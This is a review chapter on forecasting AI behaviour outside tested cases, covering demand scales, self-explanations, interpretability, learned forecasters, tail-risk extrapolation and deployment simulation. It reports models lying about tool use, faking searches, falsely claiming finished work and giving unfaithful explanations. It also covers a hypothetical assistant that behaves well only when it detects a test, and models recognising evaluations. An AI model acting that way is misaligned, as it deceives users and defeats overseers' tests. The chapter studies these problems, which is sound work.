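Both refund rules fit the March record, so the analyst needs other evidence to choose between them for a week of storms. Researchers have studied four possible sources: the demands of each task, the AI's own explanations, the activity inside its network, and forecasts from other AI systems trained to make them.

Each source of evidence relies on some regularity in the AI's behaviour, such as failing more often as tasks get harder. Researchers can identify a regularity on some kinds of task and check whether it holds on others. If it does, that is some reason to expect it to hold on kinds nobody has tested.

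The sample size is then the number of kinds of task, not the number of questions. If researchers picked 20 kinds at random and the regularity held for all of them, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of kinds where it fails would be about 14 percent, however many questions they asked of each kind. That limit would not apply to kinds they had no chance of picking.

### How demanding is the task?

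A model's average score on a test is weak evidence of how it will do on any one question. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question by what it demands and each model by the level of demand it can handle. Their method assumes that a model fails more often as demands rise, and that the same few demands matter whatever the question is about.

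They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high), with three example questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, since getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right. A separate rating from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

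In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, they expect about one person in 10^(l−1) to answer a question of level l correctly, or one in 1,000 at level 4. Nearly all adults know where Sally will look, so the rule fits this example badly. They acknowledge that the scales still need proper calibration.

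GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings closely matched their consensus.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They calculate the share the model gets right at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which has the form

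P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(k(d − a))).

Here d is the demand, a is the model's ability, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50 percent. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 percent of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40 percent, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each difficulty level would not change. An ability can therefore carry over to a new mix of questions even when the average would be different.

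The next table compares the profile of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, with typical questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems).

| | Model's ability | Demand, GSM8K | Demand, OlymMATH Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | about 4 or 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | about 4 or 5 |
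| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | about 4 or 5 |
| Share of the benchmark the model got right | | 90.5% | 13.3% |

For the school problem, every ability is at least 2.5 levels above the demand, so the forecast is success. The olympiad problem is harder to judge by eye. The model solved 13 percent of such problems, though someone might expect about half because no ability is far below the demand. One likely reason for the lower rate is that these problems make several high demands at once. A model with an even chance of meeting each of three independent demands would meet all three only one time in eight.

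To make their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each model's own results. The forest uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They tested this method on 15 models, first on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the training data.

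| Questions to predict | Chance of ranking a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong | Average gap between forecast and actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| New tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

Guessing would score 50 percent in the middle column. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same forecasts from the text of the question. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but it fell to 79 percent on new tasks and lost much more than the random forest did on new benchmarks. The ratings leave out most of what is in the text, which probably helps here, because a predictor that never sees the wording can't rely on phrases that happen to go with success in one benchmark.

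Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the method, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent and describes the predictions as working even on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figure in the paper is 88.2 percent for GPT-4o, which is a ranking score like those in the middle column, not a share of correct predictions. That score is the highest for any of the 15 models and comes from familiar tasks.

The method's predictions extend well beyond the benchmarks used to fit them, but they are somewhat less accurate on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the training questions, since chemistry questions, for example, combine demands in ways that few other benchmarks do. They suggest that training on a fuller range of combinations would make predictions as accurate on new tasks as on familiar ones. That is plausible but untested. The 20 benchmarks are also a small sample of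 the tasks people give to AI, and all the questions had a definite right answer. The researchers dropped about 12 percent of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

Another weakness is that the battery has very few questions above level 5 on the scales. The strongest models still got some level 5 questions right, so estimates of their highest abilities are extrapolated from the fitted curve. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models would need harder questions.

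The regularity does not hold when a model fails at something well within its abilities, as Llama-2 70B did with one of two almost identical puzzles. Both puzzles would get the same ratings, so any forecast based on the ratings would be the same for both. Such a forecast could still be accurate about how often the model fails on puzzles of that kind.

The scales could help predict whether the refund assistant will apply the airline's policy correctly. If a request about a cancelled flight is no more demanding than the March requests, which the assistant handled well, we would predict that it will follow the policy here too. That prediction favours the longer rule, but it assumes that only a lack of ability would keep the assistant from following the policy. If its training has left it reluctant to pay refunds, an ability profile won't show that. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add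 scales for such tendencies, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same rubrics in work on measuring them.

### Does the AI's own explanation help?

Suppose the assistant refuses a refund, explaining that the ticket is non-refundable and the airline did not cancel the flight. A reader can predict what it would have done if the airline had cancelled, even though no such case came up in March. The prediction is reliable only if the assistant acts on the reasons it gives, and does so in similar cases.

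In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one of their seven datasets, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor then reads about another patient from the dataset, who differs from the first in at most two features, and predicts the model's answer for that patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The other datasets cover topics such as whether an employee will leave a company and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases in total.

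Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since a predictor that is already right 80 percent of the time can gain at most 20 points, Mayne and colleagues also calculate the gain as a share of what was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 percent scores 0.2 because the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. The 18 models scored from 0.11 to 0.365.

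The researchers also tried explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some information about how they decide, not just good general reasons for the answer.

Some explanations were misleading. In 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. One such pair of cases is enough to show that the stated reason was not the model's actual reason, or not its only one.

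All five predictors were language models, so these results don't show that people would gain as much. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people gained only about two points from GPT-4's explanations. Hong and Roth also tested two AI judges on explanations by three models, including GPT-4. The stronger judge gained about 15 points on average, and the weaker one gained about 31.

The judges' scores probably overstate the difference. Participants had to guess every time, but a judge could decline if it decided there was not enough information to predict the answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time before it saw any explanations, which is worse than guessing "yes" or "no" at random. It probably declined to guess in many cases, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often.

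How much explanations helped also depended on how the experimenters altered the questions. They might replace a word, so that a question about a cheetah outrunning a car became one about a sports car, or change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" The weaker judge usually gained most from explanations when a word was replaced. For the stronger judge, changes from "all" to "some" produced some of the largest and steadiest gains. Any measurement of how much explanations help therefore depends partly on the choice of test questions.

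If explanations are useful but imperfect, developers might train models to give better ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. An AI investigator edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the mistake recurred. The parameter names had evidently misled the model, since the mistake occurred in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b.

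The researchers trained two models on thousands of explanations produced in this way. The larger model, with 397 billion weights, got better at saying whether a hint planted in a question had influenced its answer, with accuracy rising from 59 to 68 percent. The smaller, with 8 billion, did not improve. When other AI systems used the new explanations to predict the effect of edits to the prompt, weak predictors did better and strong ones did worse. Many of the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong. A strong predictor could already judge most cases well from the conversation alone, so believing these claims was more likely to make its predictions worse.

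No person made predictions in this study either. Of the three studies, only Hong and Roth's included people, and it found the smallest gain.

These experiments also used explanations to predict only close cases, which differed by a word or a couple of features. Mayne and colleagues kept the cases close on purpose, because a more distant case would test what the model knows about the world as well as whether it follows its stated reasons. The experiments don't show that an explanation given in March would hold for a customer with a completely different problem.

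The refund analyst can still use the assistant's explanations to decide what to test, because they may mention a condition the analyst has never thought of. The analyst can then copy a March conversation, change the booking so that the airline has cancelled the flight, and run it. If the assistant still refuses the refund, its explanation was wrong. If it pays, the longer rule has passed a test that wasn't in the March record, and the explanation no longer matters much as evidence.

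### Can a network's internals show which rule it will follow?

Two networks that behave identically on every familiar input may process those inputs differently, and the difference might show how each will treat unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using a setting much like the analyst's, where two rules fit all the data.

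Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as "true" or "false". Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every string in the training data satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(((". The rules give different answers only for strings like "))((", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, and the training data contained none of these.

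All 270 networks sorted familiar strings with at least 99 percent accuracy. On the unfamiliar kind, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent, roughly as the nesting rule requires. Many of the rest followed neither rule consistently. Tests on familiar strings could not have distinguished these groups.

The researchers then examined the networks' attention heads, the components that determine how strongly a network draws on each symbol. In some networks, a head gave systematically more or less weight to the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which matter only for the nesting rule. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using only familiar strings and tested whether their presence predicted how a network would treat other strings.

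They did so fairly well. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the networks that rejected most of the strings lacked one.

A prediction from internals should also be better than one from facts that are easier to obtain. The researchers' predictions from the heads met this standard only for networks trained with unfamiliar settings. For new networks trained with familiar settings, predictions from the heads ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one 85 percent of the time, while predictions from the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did so 95 percent of the time. When the researchers left out all the networks that shared a combination of settings, predictions from settings fell to 54 percent, close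 to chance, but predictions from the heads fell only to 73 percent.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. They could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's verb to the front, and in training these were always the same word. An attention head that focused on the main clause's verb predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, with a ranking score of 76 percent.

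The failures are as informative as the successes. In the bracket experiment, 18 single-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings only by their first symbol, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have got half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues think the networks picked up the rule early in training and learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. An observer who expected every network to follow one of the two sensible rules would have been wrong about all 18.

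On unfamiliar strings, a quarter of the heads of one common type also changed their role and consistently favoured the places where the nesting rule was broken. When the researchers disabled attention in networks with heads that had not switched, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely. The heads were a sign of the rule but not the mechanism behind it. Such a sign can be useful, but an observer has less reason to expect it to work in new conditions than if they understood the mechanism.

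The method also requires many networks to compare. The researchers knew that the heads were associated with nesting because they could observe how many other networks sorted unfamiliar strings. The refund analyst has only one assistant and no record of how similar assistants behave in storms. The analyst would also have to know how each refund rule is represented inside a large language model, where researchers can rarely link a part to a rule so clearly.

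The evidence from larger models is so far discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. They then let Claude use one of three tools that describe the other model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions about either of the two models they examined. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro make better predictions either.

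All three tools had helped investigators in earlier experiments find hidden quirks that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it appears in the model's internal activity but not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the names of two parameters. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the output of the one tool that the researchers analysed in detail stated a causal link between them in only 0.6 percent of the relevant cases, so the predictor still had to guess the link.

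### Training another AI to make the forecasts

Someone who only wants accurate forecasts can train a machine to make them, without asking why the AI behaves as it does. Levy and colleagues did this for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their forecaster reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from one run. It then predicts either how likely another run is to give the same answer, or how much less likely that answer would be if a given part of the prompt were missing.

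The researchers produced the training data by running the reasoning model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with a part removed, then counting how often the answer changed. The prompts were logic puzzles, mathematical word problems and factual claims to check against Wikipedia. The forecaster began as a copy of the reasoning model and learned to predict these counts from a single run. Its predictions depend on the text of a run containing signs of how stable the answer is, whether or not a reader would notice them.

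Levy and colleagues measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the forecasts and the results, which is 1 if the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and about 0 if they are useless. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster scored 0.74 on whether the answer would recur, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 and 0.22 from reading the same runs. On the effect of removing part of the prompt, the three scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.42, in that order. The researchers estimate that the forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the two larger models.

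The researchers conclude that the reasoning contains more information about future behaviour than ordinary reading reveals. Their results support this for predicting whether the answer would recur. With a second reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input lowered its score on this task from 0.57 to 0.32. For predicting the effect of removing part of the prompt, the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, although the paper describes the loss as substantial on both tasks. On this second task, the forecaster seems to have learned nearly everything from the prompt and the answer.

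These scores are for prompts from the datasets used in training. To see how well the forecaster worked on other datasets, Levy and colleagues trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third. They then gave it some training on the third dataset and tested it again.

| Dataset left out | Effect of removing part of the prompt: before, then after further training | Same answer again: before, then after further training |
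|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.37, then 0.64 | 0.24, then 0.54 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.45, then 0.66 | 0.01, then 0.44 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.65, then 0.85 | 0.12, then 0.19 |

Only the scores before further training measure extrapolation, because the further training used results from the new dataset. The scores for predicting whether the answer would recur were low on all three datasets, and on logic puzzles the forecaster did no better than chance. It had apparently learned signs of instability that were specific to its training tasks. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well such forecasters work on substantially different tasks. The forecaster's skill did carry over to a new kind of factual claim, those involving numbers, where it still outperformed both larger models without further training.

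More varied training data may help. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the same two models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. This worked much better than training them to explain themselves. The improvement carried over to conversations written by an automated tool that looks for risky behaviour and to questions with planted hints, although the training data included neither. The trained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 could by reading the conversation.

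These predictions were easier than many that people need to make, because the researchers excluded intermediate effects and cases without a clear cause. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. A different model trained on the same data predicted the models' behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models had special insight into themselves. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for models' own explanations, but they studied explanations that the models hadn't been trained to give, about decisions on patients, employees and the like, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

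A learned forecaster produces a number even when the regularity it learned no longer holds, so a forecast for a storm-week conversation looks the same as one for a conversation from March. To check whether the forecasts are still accurate, the airline would have to pick some of the new conversations, run each about ten times, and compare the results with the forecasts. This is practical for a sample, and it could reveal a collapse like the one on logic puzzles within a few hundred conversations. But it is again a test on the new cases, and the airline can't run it until it has conversations from a storm or realistic imitations of them.

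Even an accurate forecaster may leave a person with no predictive model of their own. The analyst's refund rule is short enough to remember, explain to a colleague and apply to a customer who hasn't written yet. Levy and colleagues' forecaster has billions of weights and needs one of the assistant's answers to a request before it can forecast anything about that request. The airline could use it to find refund decisions that might come out differently on another run, so that an employee can check them. But the analyst could not use it on the evening before the storm to predict whether customers with non-refundable tickets will get their money back.

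The demand scales fall somewhere in between. The forecasts come from a random forest with too many trees for anyone to follow, but its inputs are ratings that people can understand. It can also forecast before the AI has seen the question. A user could turn a model's ability profile into a rough rule, such as "reliable on problems a good school student could solve, unreliable on olympiad problems". Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the random forest but not of people using such rules. Neither Levy and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues checked whether people predict an AI better after working with a forecaster.

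## How well do tests forecast an AI's behaviour in real use?

A developer can write down a forecast before releasing an AI and later compare it with what users encountered. The refund analyst could likewise record predictions in March and check them after the storm week. Researchers have checked forecasts of how bad the worst failure will be among many more inputs than anyone tested, and of how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

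### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

If an AI passes every test, we can put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail, but we can't tell how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1 percent, although a single test would almost certainly record a refusal.

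They then turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that near the top of the range the logarithm of S falls in a straight line, as extreme value theory (the mathematics of maxima) suggests for one common family of distributions:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score among n queries should be close to the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve for the score:

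ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper has ln n − b here, which is a sign error.) The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries is then exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the airline estimates the chance p of a wrong refund in each of 1,000 test conversations. The highest estimate is 0.1 percent, the tenth highest is 0.01 percent, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. Going from one conversation in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −ln p by three quarters, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in conversations multiplies it by three quarters again.

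| Conversations | Highest chance of a wrong refund in any of them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

If the airline had run each test conversation only once, it would probably have seen no wrong refunds and had no warning of this rise.

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by rerunning a conversation takes tens of thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing a specific harmful sentence and calculating its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often, and corrects for the difference. This method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

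Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000.

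The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. Only 34 percent were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, forecast too low 72 percent of the time.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. In cases where no test query had more than a 50 percent chance of eliciting that information but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75 percent of the time.

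These experiments extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. The test queries and the later ones came from the same generator, and the method assumes that the distribution of queries stays the same. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes, for example because attackers learn which requests work.

### When the tests lack a rare kind of input

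The forecast can fail even when the distribution doesn't change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The paper forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

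They trace such errors partly to chance variation in the ten or so highest scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true curve may also bend away from the straight line, in either direction. The most serious underestimates can occur when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of input on which the model does much worse.

They tested this last problem on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimized against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while the 891 prompts that followed usually contained at least one. In those cases, the line described only the ordinary prompts.

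Schwarzer and Niekum improved the forecast by changing the AI. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the highest scores in the deployment set. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't seen in training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training that left the model almost unchanged reduced this error by a factor of about 3.

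This training requires examples of the rare inputs, and the researchers tested it only on new cases of the kinds they had trained on. It therefore offers little protection against kinds of input nobody has thought of. Training against a measure of risk can also make the measure less reliable. For example, a model might learn to reveal the password later in its reply, after the part the measure covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies and found no leaks.

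### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Most harmful behaviour in ordinary use is rare but not extremely rare, and a developer may want to know how often it will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests a way to forecast this. The researchers pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They delete the old model's reply to each message and everything after it, then have the new model write a reply instead. An AI grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. The rate of each kind in these replies is the forecast for the new model.

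After release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. This was after the release, but nobody on the team had looked at the results yet, so the team could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them.

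The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
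| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had carried out a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

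### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the 20 behaviours. Over the three changes of model, the real rate of one of these nine behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right in 84 percent of such cases.

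The comparison is small, and half of the difficult prompts' errors were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. The errors on extremism are still a weakness of the difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse.

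The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which are common. The previous model's rates would provide much of that knowledge.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a forecast that assumed no change (p = 0.66). The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this difference to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. Of the two, though, only the simulation can warn of a change, and it clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would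 lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have discovered it before release. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it is only limited evidence that the search would find others.

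If a grader always missed some kind of deception, the forecast for that kind would look perfect. Some of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intentions.

### Where the errors came from

The forecasts could be wrong because users brought different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. Let A be the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate when it continues its own, and R its real rate. Then

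A/R = (A/B) × (B/R).

The left side is the error of the forecast. A/B measures the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same in both. B/R measures the effect of the simulation, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both. The two errors can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation was inaccurate mainly because they had generated the replies with different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. The 3,000 refund tests have the same weakness if the airline runs them on a copy of the booking system that differs from the real one.

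The change in conversations mattered less here partly because these were successive versions of one product, only months apart. When the researchers based the simulations on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64 percent of the time, these simulations still correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may be a poor guide if a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will use it differently.

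Even a single model's rates varied over time, and for the typical behaviour they varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. The choice of model may still matter substantially, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during this period, and for some behaviours the differences between releases were larger.

The method also needs enough conversations for the failure to appear in them. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

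### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the AI acts through tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. To make these more realistic, they gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model.

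Another AI judged the simulation's realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and picking the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information, but 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, so it could no longer tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 continued its own tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

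This is good evidence that the simulation resembled the original setting, but weaker evidence about forecasts for a new model, because the paper gives predicted rates for GPT-5.5 without comparing them with how GPT-5.5 later behaved. A new model may also approach a task very differently, in which case the original record helps little in inventing realistic responses.

### When an AI can tell that it is being tested

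Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour in tests will differ from its behaviour in real use, and more tests can't correct that difference.

Suppose the refund assistant correctly classifies 99 percent of the airline's tests as tests, but also classifies 5 percent of real conversations as tests. It always follows the refund rule in conversations it classifies as tests, and breaks the rule in 1 percent of the others. Its error rate is then 0.01 percent in tests and 0.95 percent in real use. The analyst would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 tests and, if so, would conclude that the error rate was at most 0.1 percent.

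The recognition rates in this example are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It identified 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Simulating conversations by replaying real ones removed nearly all of these signs. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent of real conversations that it wrongly labelled as tests.

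GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed the same pattern. In tests for scheming and cheating, 62 to 76 percent of cases included reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. Explicit statements that its alignment was being tested appeared in 1 to 27 percent of cases in those tests and 0.018 percent in real use.

Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real conversations. The weakest models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89 percent of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families they compared. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what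 a company's own users write.

Li and colleagues also found that every model they tested was more likely to judge a conversation real if a Claude model had written the AI's side of it. This effect remained when they removed up to nine messages from the end and had another model rewrite them, so the earlier messages in a replayed conversation may still affect whether a new model thinks the conversation is real. Williams and colleagues' figure of 5.1 percent doesn't rule this out, because they measured it by having GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, not an older model's.

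More realistic settings can't remove every sign of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used this method and found that the model, Beam, mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as with real prompts, except in tests of whether users could trick it into breaking its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this, as it found that the internal activity of every model it examined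 differed between test prompts and real ones.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a gap of more than 1 percent between compliance in the two settings in only 5 of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising tests changed models' safety-related behaviour.

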